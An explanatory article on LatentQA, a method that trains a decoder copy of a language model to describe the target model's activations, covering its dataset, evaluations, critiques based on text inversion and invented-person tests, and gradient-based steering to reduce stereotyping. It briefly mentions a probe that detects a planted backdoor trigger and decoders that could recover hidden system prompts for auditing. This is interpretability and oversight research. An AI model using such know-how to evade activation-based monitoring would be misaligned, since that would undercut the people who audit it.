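# LatentQA: training language models to answer questions about their own activations

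## How a decoder is trained to answer questions about activations

LatentQA is the task of answering open-ended questions, in ordinary language, about a language model's activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt named the task in *LatentQA* (2024) and proposed a training method for it, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). LIT fine-tunes a copy of a language model, meaning it continues the copy's training on new examples, so that the copy can answer questions about activations taken from the original. The original is called the target model and the copy is called the decoder. For example, a user might run a short biography through the target model, give the resulting activations to the decoder, and ask what biases the target model has about that person.

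The paper went online on 11 December 2024, was revised in March 2026 and was published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The core method and the size of the dataset stayed the same, but the framing changed. The first abstract compares LIT to a technique for teaching language models about images, whereas the revised *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) presents the decoder as a more expressive kind of probe, the standard tool for reading activations. Both comparisons help explain what LIT does.

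### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a vector for each one. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the eight-billion-parameter model from Meta on which Pan and colleagues ran most of their experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and then a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. With h(ℓ) standing for the vectors after layer ℓ:

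ĥ(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = ĥ(ℓ) + MLP(ĥ(ℓ))

The activation of a token at layer ℓ is that token's vector in h(ℓ). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The plus signs mean that each step adds to a running total, called the residual stream. Later layers therefore usually retain a trace of the original word, along with information that attention has brought in from earlier words. An activation from a middle layer mixes the token's identity, its context, and information used to predict what comes next, so a person can't read it just by looking at it.

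### What probes, lenses and untrained copies could do

The most common way to read an activation is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations with known labels (from sentences marked positive or negative, say) and fits a simple function, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction, either a number or a label. Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a probe on a model with a planted backdoor that scored inputs containing the trigger above inputs without it more than 99% of the time. But a researcher has to choose the category first and find labelled examples of it, so a probe trained on sentiment can't detect that the model is about to change the subject.

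The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no labels. It multiplies an activation from some middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last one:

scores = W(unembed) · h(ℓ)

This gives a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if computation stopped there. But middle layers need not store information in the format the output step uses, and the readout gets much worse in early layers. Even when the readout works, a single token cannot describe how the model will respond to a nervous user.

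Two papers from early 2024 use the language model itself to translate its activations into text. Both rely on patching, which means replacing a model's activations at chosen positions with activations from another run. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on a source text, saves one activation, and then runs the model again on a second prompt designed to extract the information in that activation. To decode the activation of the token "CEO", for example, it uses a prompt of repeated items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and overwrites the vector at the question mark. The model continues the pattern and tends to repeat whatever the new vector represents. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) similarly asks the model to repeat or summarise a message. The message is a series of placeholder tokens, five in the paper's experiments, whose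 vectors are overwritten at layer 3 with the activation being decoded.

Neither method involves any training, and both worked fairly well. Patchscopes significantly outperformed probes on six of twelve tasks involving facts and common sense, and SelfIE did about as well as a probe with 100 training samples at recovering the states of objects in a text game. Their weakness is that the copy was not trained on this kind of input. Its layer 3 normally receives vectors that the first layers have built from word embeddings, but here it receives a vector from a much higher layer, computed in a different conversation. Pan and colleagues call such systems brittle for this reason. Barez and colleagues likewise say that the patched vector pushes the copy outside the range of states it had in training, and that parts of the original information may be distorted or lost. Chen and colleagues had hypothesised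 that the additive structure of the layers would give them a common format, which would make such transfers safe, but this seems to be only partly true.

An untrained copy's output can also include information that wasn't in the activation. In one example, the copy interprets an activation as a sentence about Mount Everest being a popular tourist attraction. The activation may have encoded only "Mount Everest", with the copy adding the rest from learned associations. Chen and colleagues, who give this example, therefore score each word of an interpretation by how much its probability rises when the activation is present. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn more generally that computation after the patch can add information. For example, a copy that receives the vector for France and a prompt about capitals can answer "Paris" from facts stored in its own weights. Training can fix the format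 mismatch, but there is no obvious reason why it should fix this problem.

Pan and colleagues count as LatentQA systems both Patchscopes and SelfIE, which predate the term. They added the step of training the decoder, and a successor paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), credits them with introducing both the task and the method.

### The idea LIT took from image models

Training a decoder requires activations paired with descriptions, and no such dataset existed. Researchers who wanted language models to talk about pictures had faced a similar shortage. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) addressed it by using a text-only version of GPT-4 to generate the data. The researchers gave GPT-4 each picture's captions and the coordinates of the objects in it, and asked it to write questions and answers as if it could see the picture. This produced 158,000 examples, which included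 plain descriptions and questions that required some reasoning. An image encoder then turned each picture into vectors, a learned matrix converted those into the format of word embeddings, and the language model was trained to produce GPT-4's answers.

LIT replaces the picture with activations and the caption with the text of the prompt. It doesn't need the learned matrix, because the decoder is a copy of the target model and their vectors have the same length.

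### One training example from start to finish

Most prompts give little to describe. If a user asks what colour the sky is, for example, the model answers in its default style. Pan and colleagues therefore put an instruction, called the control prompt, before the user's ordinary message, called the stimulus prompt. The model's reply is called the completion.

In the paper's example, the control prompt is an instruction to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the model's next reply. In the stimulus prompt, a user says they have been thinking about setting ambitious goals but feel hesitant, and asks for some thoughts. In the completion, the assistant urges the user to aim high and boasts that it surpassed its own last goal "without breaking a sweat". The researchers then record the target model's activations at layer 15 as it processes this text.

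The same dialogue supports three kinds of question-answer pair, which differ in the activations the decoder gets:

- **Control.** The decoder receives activations from the control prompt. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the right answer is that they briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory.
- **Stimulus.** The decoder receives activations from the user's message only. The question is how the model will express itself when asked about past difficulties. The right answer is that it will recount them with "a flair of superiority and ease".
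- **Stimulus and completion.** The decoder receives activations from the message and the reply, again without the control prompt. The question is what the model would contribute to a conversation about realistic expectations, and the answer is that other people may need those, but for the model extraordinary outcomes are the norm.

The decoder can learn from the stimulus pair, even though nothing in a hesitant message about goals suggests superiority, because the target model processed the control prompt and the stimulus as one continuous text. When it reached the word "ambitious", attention at each layer weighted all the earlier positions, including "triumphant" and "hubris", and added a blend of their contents to the vector at "ambitious". After about fifteen layers, that vector differs from the one the same word would have had without the control prompt. The difference remains even when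 the decoder doesn't receive the control prompt's activations.

The activations for the user's message may not contain the whole instruction, because the target model can attend directly to the control prompt when it starts to write its reply. The method depends on those activations containing enough of the instruction anyway.

### The dataset and three design decisions

The full LatentQA dataset has 16,732 examples. In just under half of them, the control prompt specifies how the target model should behave, either by setting a goal (4,670 examples) or by assigning a persona (3,359). In the other 8,703, the control prompt supplies information, such as a story about space or a fact about the 1996 Olympics. Pan and colleagues call this last group extractive question answering.

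The researchers wrote a first list of control prompts by hand. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, extended the list, expanded each entry into a dialogue, and wrote the questions and answers. The paper gives the instructions to o1-preview in paraphrase, and they illustrate some problems with synthetic data. The researchers told the model to avoid nostalgia, calmness and joy, because it picked those emotions too often, and to use the words "fleeting" and "hint" sparingly. They also told it not to write stimulus prompts that reveal the goal. For example, if the goal is to pose a paradox, the user shouldn't mention liking brain teasers, because a decoder could then guess the goal from the user's message. The questions also must not reveal the goal or contain their own answers.

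Pan and colleagues found in early experiments that decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise. They identify three choices that helped, but do not report separate scores for them.

Some training examples mask the control prompt, so the decoder gets none of its activations. The residual stream preserves the original words, so without masking the decoder could find "triumphant hubris" in those activations. It could then paraphrase the phrase without learning anything about how the model represents an intention. The control examples keep these activations, so the decoder can still take this shortcut on part of the training data. Examples that include the completion have a different leak, because the boasting appears in the words of the reply.

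The second choice is to train the decoder on a mix of all three data types: instructions, messages that follow an instruction, and finished replies. Someone might later want to use the decoder on any of these.

The third concerns whether the completion follows the control prompt. The target model did not always comply when merely told to imagine being something, and a label that describes a hubristic assistant is wrong if the assistant was polite and modest. A more emphatic control prompt helps, but it is more reliable to have a more capable model write the whole dialogue, including the completion. The 2024 version of the paper reports using the more capable model, and the 2026 version reports using both methods.

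### The training objective and set-up

For each example, let Act be the activations from the target model, q the question, and a the answer, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. Training adjusts the decoder's trainable weights θ to maximise the log-probability of the answer, added up over the dataset:

log p(a | Act, q; θ) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | Act, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the ordinary objective for training a language model on text, except that the text follows activations from outside the decoder. Maximising this objective is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

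The decoder receives a row of dummy tokens followed by the question. When computation reaches the chosen layer, the target model's activations replace the vectors at the dummy positions, and the decoder continues from there. A typical input is around 50 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers in total. The decoder starts as an exact copy of the target model and is trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them as the product of two narrow matrices. Pan and colleagues applied LoRA to both the attention and the MLP parts, using rank 32, which means the narrow side of each matrix is 32 numbers wide. They trained on four A100 graphics processors with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 128. They also trained a decoder for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on the same dataset.

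Once trained, the decoder can answer new questions without further training. The log-probability it assigns to an answer has a gradient with respect to the activations, and this gradient can be used to steer the target model.

### Choosing where to read and where to write

The remaining two settings are the layer of the target model from which to take activations and the layer of the decoder at which to insert them. Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each of 25 combinations and tested it on 500 held-out control prompts produced by the same procedure as the training data. Lower scores on this test are better.

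| Write to layer | Read from 0 | Read from 7 | Read from 15 | Read from 22 | Read from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | **1.013** | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

These figures are almost certainly losses, although the paper labels them "perplexity". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 1.013 would mean that the decoder typically gave the correct token a probability of nearly 99%, which is not believable for free-form sentences. A loss of 1.013 corresponds to a probability of about 36%. The paper also refers to the lowest test loss when describing the sweep, and its curves for different dataset sizes run between about 1.00 and 1.10, which matches the best values here.

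Reading at layer 15 and writing at layer 0 worked best, and LatentQA uses that combination in its experiments. LatentQA attributes the result to middle layers holding the richest meaning, and to the decoder having the most layers to process activations inserted at the bottom. Inserting layer-15 vectors at layer 0 creates the same kind of mismatch that caused problems for the untrained copies, but this decoder has been trained to handle it. The exact choice may not matter much. Writing at layer 7 instead is worse by 0.004, and with one number per combination it is hard to say whether that difference is real. Writing at late layers is much worse.

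A decoder that reads activations at layer 0 reaches a test loss of 1.165, which corresponds to a probability of about 31% per correct token, compared with 36% for the best setting. At layer 0 an activation has been through at most one round of attention, so the words of the user's message can have picked up little from the control prompt. Some of the decoder's performance must therefore come from examples that give it direct access to the control prompt or the completion, and some probably comes from the predictable phrasing of o1-preview's answers. A low loss on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a decoder reads more than surface information from activations. The same caution applies to the finding that the loss keeps falling with larger models and more data.

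### Labels without ground truth

o1-preview never had access to an activation. It wrote every question and answer from the text of the dialogue, and training then treats those answers as correct descriptions of what Llama's activations contain. The abstract on the ICLR page for *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

The training relies on two assumptions. The first is that the activations given to the decoder hold the content of the instruction in some recoverable form. The second is that a label that accurately describes the text also accurately describes Llama. This may fail where o1-preview wrote the completion, because the labels then describe the behaviour of an assistant that o1-preview made up, and Llama only processed the transcript. If Llama would have ignored the instruction to be hubristic, its activations might reflect that, and the label would be wrong about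 Llama.

Nobody can check a label against an activation the way they can check a caption against a photograph. When a label mentions something the activation lacks, the training objective still rewards the decoder for producing it. The decoder can then only guess what usually goes with such a message, and it states the guess fluently and confidently. Pan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that training on activations without ground truth labels risks teaching the decoder to hallucinate. They also warned that a model's working definition of a concept may differ from a human one, a limitation that the 2026 version no longer lists.

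The 2026 version keeps the warning about hallucination. It argues, however, that a decoder that made things up could not have beaten Patchscopes by an average of 38 percentage points at extracting facts with known answers, or steered the target model towards behaviour that was not in the decoder's training data. These results rule out a decoder that ignores its input, but they don't show how the decoder gets its answers. It could recover the words of the prompt from the activations and then reason from those words, as o1-preview did, and it would satisfy the training objective equally well.

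## Reading activations, and whether the answers come from them

To test what their decoder could read from activations, Pan and colleagues asked it to identify a persona that a hidden instruction had given the target model, and to give facts about people, countries and products mentioned in a text. It scored well on both tests. Critics have since shown that a model can do just as well on the fact test without any activations, so it is unclear where the decoder's answers come from.

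### The hidden-persona test

The target model received a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) of the form "Pretend you are X". It then replied to the same five everyday requests for every persona. The easy list mixed 25 scientists, political figures and fictional characters, including Cleopatra, Gandalf and Thomas the Tank Engine. The hard list had 25 scientists. None of the personas appeared in the decoder's training data.

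The decoder received activations only from the user's turn, not from the system prompt or the reply. It answered questions such as what the assistant's most famous discovery was, and GPT-4 used those answers to pick a name from the list. SelfIE, the untrained method from 2024, went through the same procedure. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the whole visible dialogue, including the replies, and asked it to identify the persona. Whenever a method failed, it got another dialogue, up to five.

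LIT beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one, and beat SelfIE by 76 and 77.3 points. Pan and colleagues also ran the test on Gemma-3-4b-it. The Llama scores for GPT-4 and SelfIE below are calculated from these gaps and LIT's own scores.

| Target model | Method | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LIT | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 with the dialogue | about 97% | about 73% |
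| Llama-3-8B | SelfIE | about 24% | about 15% |
| Gemma-3-4b | LIT | 90% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-4b | Prompting with the dialogue | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-4b | SelfIE | 24% | 16% |

The 2.7-point lead means very little. In a single pass over 25 personas, one persona is worth 4 points. All four gaps are multiples of 1/75, so the researchers probably averaged three passes, which would make 2.7 points two answers out of 75. GPT-4's score was also so close to perfect that LIT could hardly beat it. The 18.7-point lead is about 14 answers out of 75, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the pattern reverses on Gemma, where LIT leads by 14 points on the easy list and by only 4, a single persona, on the hard one. It seems safe to say that LIT beats a strong model that has only the dialogue, but the size of its advantage is much less certain, as is whether that advantage is greatest when the personas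 are similar.

One example shows where the advantage could come from. The target model is pretending to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and hints that it is a codebreaker. Alan Turing is on the same list and also broke codes, so the dialogue fits both men. GPT-4 can't tell which one the model is playing, but the decoder's answers contain details specific to Shannon.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test with smaller Llama models, using a target and decoder of equal size. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters scored 30%, 96% and 100% on the easy list, and 12%, 88% and 92% on the hard list. Nearly all of the improvement comes between one and three billion, and going from three to eight billion adds only one correct persona on each list. Because the target and decoder grow together, the cause of the improvement isn't clear. A larger decoder may be better at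 reading activations, and it has also learned more facts about people such as Gregor Mendel. A larger target may also represent its persona more clearly.

### The fact-extraction test

In the second test, the target model read a short phrase containing a subject, such as "the World Cup winner Italy". The decoder received the activations and a question about the subject, such as what Italy's currency is. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens. Pan and colleagues tested six relations and averaged the results over the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

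| Relation | LIT | Linear probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 86.9% | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Food to country | 68.9% | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Athlete to position | 65.2% | **75.9%** | 51.0% |
| Athlete to sport | 90.4% | 53.8% | 28.9% |
| Product to company | 71.5% | 58.9% | 28.0% |
| Star to constellation | 39.2% | 17.5% | 24.6% |
| Average | 70% | 38% | 32% |

LIT scores highest on every relation except athlete position, where the probe leads by more than ten points. None of these relations were in LIT's training data.

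However, the 32-point lead over probes comes from comparing a decoder on one model with probes on an older one. Pan and colleagues took the probe scores from the Patchscopes paper, where Ghandeharioun and colleagues had measured them on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, and averaged them over all of its layers. The probes also had very little training data, since half of the twelve tasks in that study had fewer than 40 examples. The lead therefore doesn't show how well a probe would do on Llama 3.

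The Patchscopes scores also vary a lot. On GPT-J, Patchscopes averaged about 52% on these six relations, against 32% in Pan and colleagues' run on Llama 3. In a later replication on Llama 3.1, it scored 38%, and then 49% when the researchers ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel. LIT scored 64% in that replication, so it led Patchscopes by 26 or 15 points, depending on the run, rather than the 38 points in Pan and colleagues' run.

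### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) report the replication in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which appeared at ICML. They use "privileged information" to mean information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A decoder that only reports what was in the input isn't much use for interpretability, because the researcher already has the input.

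As a first control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, without the activations. On Llama it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. On Mistral's Ministral-8B it averaged 0.68, while LIT averaged 0.61. Among the individual relations on Llama, LIT did significantly better on athletes' positions and sports, and the text-only model did better on the origins of foods, a set with just 36 examples.

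This result is more about the test than about LIT. The decoder is a copy of the target, so it has the same geographical facts in its weights. If it can recover the word "Italy" from the activations, it can name the currency without finding the currency there. A high score therefore shows that the activations still identify the subject, but not whether the answer came from the activations or from the decoder's own weights.

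Li and colleagues next checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for a decoder to work this way. They trained a copy of Llama to reproduce the input from the layer-15 activations, a task called text inversion, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. When given every token's activations, as LIT is, the copy rebuilt the fact-test phrases almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original. A second copy, trained to work from only one token's activation, recovered the general meaning but not the details. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a team's move to the Toyota Center in 2007.

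They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, which answered the questions without any activations. Its average was again about 0.64. LIT still did better on athletes, but answers from the rebuilt text were as good or better on the other four relations. Inversion is therefore enough to explain most of LIT's performance on this test, though the experiment doesn't show that LIT's decoder works by inversion.

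*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this deliberately. It trains one model to rebuild the text from an activation and has a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. A user can at least inspect the text each answer is based on, which LIT doesn't allow.

### Invented people

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues built one, called PersonaQA, around 72 invented people. Each has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and music genre. The researchers fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 synthetic biographies and interviews. They gave each target the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked a LIT decoder, trained only on the LatentQA dataset, about that person.

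There are three versions. In the original one, the attributes suit the name: Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the attributes, so that he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays Zephyrball. These are LIT's scores on Llama, including one set where the target had learned the shuffled facts but the researchers marked the answers against the original ones:

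| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Shuffled target, original answers | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 49% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

The 94% is the most damaging result in the study. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, but the decoder, reading the target's activations, answered Pakistan. It evidently recovered the name and guessed from it, as any language model would. Someone who tested only the original version would have seen 72% and concluded that the decoder could read biographical facts out of a model.

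The zeros are harder to interpret. When prompted directly, the fantasy target recalled between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute, so it had learned some of them. But a model that can state someone's favourite sport when asked doesn't necessarily compute it while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". If the fact isn't in those activations, even a faithful decoder couldn't find it there.

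Li and colleagues have some evidence on this from a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged 25% accuracy, against roughly 10% for guessing. So the activations seem to hold some of the information, though a probe trained on 160 people could find little of it.

In the same experiment, they taught the decoder about those 160 people before its LIT training, and tested it on the other 40. LIT now averaged 24%. They conclude that a decoder may need to share its target's knowledge to describe it. The result can also be interpreted more favorably for LIT. The decoder had learned nothing about the 40 test people, so perhaps it only needed the vocabulary of the fantasy world and read the rest from the activations, about as well as the probe did. But if some values were more common than others, guessing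 would score above 10%, and LIT's margin over it would shrink.

Finally, they paired this better-informed decoder with an ordinary Llama that had never learned about the fantasy world. They argue that a faithful decoder should score zero here. LIT averaged 27%, with 12% on countries and 45% on foods. Zero is too strict a baseline for deciding whether the decoder recalled facts about particular people, because guessing among ten countries gets about 10% right. Only the foods score is better than guessing. For reading a model, though, it hardly matters whether the decoder recalled or guessed, because either way it described people the target knew nothing about.

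The decoder can also take its answer from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. It corrected a tentative suggestion of the forint to the New Zealand dollar, but agreed when told that the currency must be the shekel. Neutral rephrasings of the question lowered its accuracy by about 4 points on average, but by far more on some relations.

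Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual questions. Li and colleagues' appendices add two other tasks, but both use untrained, Patchscopes-style patching, so neither tests LIT directly. In one, the decoder describes a person from the activation of the person's name. A decoder that hadn't learned the shuffled facts got 1–3% of the details right, whether or not the target model had learned them. When both models had learned them, the score rose to between 19% and 35%. The results don't include a decoder that had learned the facts paired with a target that hadn't, so they don't show whether the decoder's own knowledge was enough.

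The other task gives the target a list of attributes ending in "Their name is" and asks the decoder for the name. The decoder produced the full name 15–19% of the time when it had matching knowledge, and never when it didn't. Without that knowledge, it still produced part of the name up to 14% of the time from the last layers. Li and colleagues explain that the target was already about to output the first name in those layers, so the patched activation passed that word to the decoder. They suggest the logit lens as a better tool for recovering the target's next word.

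### Facts that are not in the input

*Activation Oracles* answers the objection with a decoder trained on more varied data. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. The target models learned the shuffled facts. The oracles, trained only on activations from the original models, had to answer questions about each person from the person's name.

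On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The input contained only a name, and the shuffling had removed the link between names and attributes, so the oracle can't get these answers through text inversion.

The scores are low, and some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. Shuffled attributes are still ordinary ones, so a decoder that has learned to give short, common answers will sometimes name the right food or sport. Running the same oracle on a target that had never learned the biographies would show how often this happens. The Claude result is also hard to interpret. Every training mixture did about equally well there, so the more varied data can't be the reason for the 35%. But on Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA dataset did poorly, which fits what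 Li and colleagues found for LIT.

Nobody knows what a good score would be. The fine-tuned target models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. *Activation Oracles* takes this as a sign that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. Oddly, for Llama and Qwen, the oracles answered the yes/no questions more accurately than the target models did.

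That 80% also means the facts aren't privileged information in the strict sense, since a researcher could get most of them by asking the target. PersonaQA tests whether the knowledge came from the target or from the decoder, and here the oracles seem to have got at least a little of it from the target.

A related method, the natural language autoencoder, provides cleaner evidence against inversion. In this method, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses versions of one base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three versions read the same text, the describing model gave a different answer for each. A decoder that only recovered the text would have given the same answer each time.

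That design holds the text fixed and changes the model, which the fact-extraction test did not do. Many evaluations still don't separate the effects of the text from those of the model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) name text inversion as a reason that oracles remain hard to evaluate.

### Does the hidden-persona test escape the objection?

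The comparison with GPT-4 partly addresses whether the decoder's answers come from the activations. GPT-4 had all the visible text and did worse than LIT, so the decoder must have had information that GPT-4 couldn't get from the dialogue. In the Shannon example, knowing more about codebreakers wouldn't have helped, because the dialogue fit both men.

But the target's prompt also contained the words "Pretend you are Claude Shannon". Traces of those words reach the activations of the user's turn, and LIT's training rewards the decoder for detecting them. The decoder may therefore recover the name from the hidden prompt and add Shannon's discoveries from its own knowledge. This would still be inversion, though of a harder kind than Li and colleagues demonstrated, because they rebuilt text from its own activations, while the decoder would have to recover words that came earlier.

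Recovering the system prompt would be useful to an auditor who doesn't have it, but would add nothing for the developer who wrote it. Pan and colleagues want the decoder to predict how the model will behave. The persona test can't distinguish this from recovering the instruction, because when the target follows its instruction well, both give the same answer. A more informative test would use a target that is told to be Shannon and ignores the instruction. A decoder that recovers the prompt would still answer Shannon, while one that reads the model's intentions would describe an ordinary assistant.

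## Steering a model through the decoder

Researchers can also use the decoder to steer the target model, changing its behaviour by changing its activations. They describe the behaviour they want in words, and the decoder supplies a gradient that shows how to change the activations to fit the description. Pan and colleagues used this method to reduce stereotyping, change the tone of a model's writing and give it new personas. It worked about as well as the best alternatives they tried. They also treat its success as evidence that the decoder reads activations correctly, but that claim is harder to defend.

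### From a wish to a change in the weights

Suppose a user wants the model to speak like a pirate. The procedure has five steps:

1. The target model processes the prompt "Please speak like a pirate", and the researchers record its activations.
2. The decoder answers 15 fixed questions about those activations, such as how the assistant will express itself and what its overall tone is. One answer might be "Like a pirate". These question-answer pairs now define the goal.
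3. The target model processes an ordinary instruction from Dolly, a public dataset, with no mention of pirates. The researchers record these activations too.
4. The decoder receives the new activations with one of the questions, and computes how improbable the pirate answer is. This is the loss.
5. The researchers calculate how the activations would have to change to make the answer more probable, and how the target's weights would have to change to produce such activations. They adjust the weights slightly in that direction, and repeat the process with other instructions and questions.

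For one instruction s and one question-answer pair (q, a), the loss is:

loss(φ) = −log p(a | Act(s; φ), q; θ)

The decoder's weights θ now stay fixed, and φ stands for a small set of new weights in the target model, on which its activations Act(s; φ) depend. The chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∂loss/∂φ = ∂loss/∂Act · ∂Act/∂φ

The decoder provides the first factor, which shows how to change the activations, and the target model provides the second, which shows how its weights affect them.

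The decoder's own answers are closer to the phrasing it saw in training than answers a user could write by hand. The procedure trains the target so that, when it is given no instruction, the decoder describes the target's activations as if the instruction were there.

The new weights are a LoRA correction, as in the decoder's training, but of rank 8 instead of 32. They apply to the attention and MLP parts of layers 0 to 15. Pan and colleagues tried taking activations only from layer 15, and also from each layer in turn, with one update per layer. Going through each layer steered better, although the decoder had trained only on activations from layer 15.

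LIT steering changes the model's weights, so the gradient steps through the decoder happen during training, and the steered model then runs without the decoder. Changing the activations directly would leave the weights alone, but every new message would need its own series of gradient steps. LIT steering is therefore a form of fine-tuning, which matters when comparing it with methods that only add something to the activations.

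### The bias test

The main test uses *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 1,508 sentence pairs collected from crowd workers in the United States. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. For example, one says that people who live in trailer parks are alcoholics, and the other says the same of people who live in mansions. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age.

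Pan and colleagues report two measures. The first is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The ideal is 50%, not lower, because a model that had learned no American stereotypes should favour that sentence about half the time. But a model could also reach 50% through strong preferences in opposite directions that cancel out. The second measure would reveal those preferences. It is the average absolute gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences, and smaller is better. Llama's gap of 4.05 without steering corresponds to one sentence being about 57 times as probable as the other.

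The researchers compared LIT with four other methods:

- **Prompting** puts "Pretend you are unbiased." before each sentence.
- **RepE** (representation engineering), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a direction in activation space that separates two opposite prompts, here about being an unbiased or a biased person. This test used a version that trains the model's weights to imitate a push along that direction.
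- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on unbiased sentences from StereoSet, a dataset much like the test set.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) uses the same dataset, but trains the model to prefer unbiased sentences to biased ones.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: average gap | Llama-3-8B: stereotyped | Gemma-3-4b: average gap | Gemma-3-4b: stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3% ± 1.2 | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3% ± 1.2 |
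| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9% ± 1.1 | 8.44 ± 0.21 | **50.8% ± 1.1** |
| RepE | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5% ± 1.2 | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9% ± 1.2 |
| SFT | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5% ± 1.2 | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7% ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2% ± 1.2 |
| LIT | **3.70 ± 0.09** | **60.9% ± 1.2** | **5.07 ± 0.13** | 47.6% ± 1.2 |

LIT has the best Llama scores on both measures, without using any examples of biased and unbiased sentences. Pan and colleagues say it is the only method that significantly reduces bias on both. The margins are probably standard errors, because a score of 64% on 1,508 pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If so, and if the steered and unsteered results count as independent samples, LIT's improvements are about 2.8 and 2.0 standard errors, and DPO's are about 1.8 and 1.5. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so both of LIT's improvements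 are significant, the second only barely, and neither of DPO's is.

Although only LIT's result is significant, LIT isn't significantly better than DPO. They differ by less than one standard error on each measure, and the difference in percentage is about 12 of the 1,508 pairs. The samples also aren't independent, since every method scored the same sentences. A paired test, which looks at how the result for each pair changed, would be better and probably more sensitive. It might strengthen LIT's result, but it might also make DPO's significant. Neither test would show how much the scores vary between training runs.

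On Gemma, LIT again has the smallest gap, but it overshoots the ideal 50%, and DPO and prompting both come closer. The percentage isn't enough to judge a method, though. Prompting brought Gemma almost exactly to 50% while increasing the average gap from 5.59 to 8.44, so the model's preferences became stronger and happened to balance.

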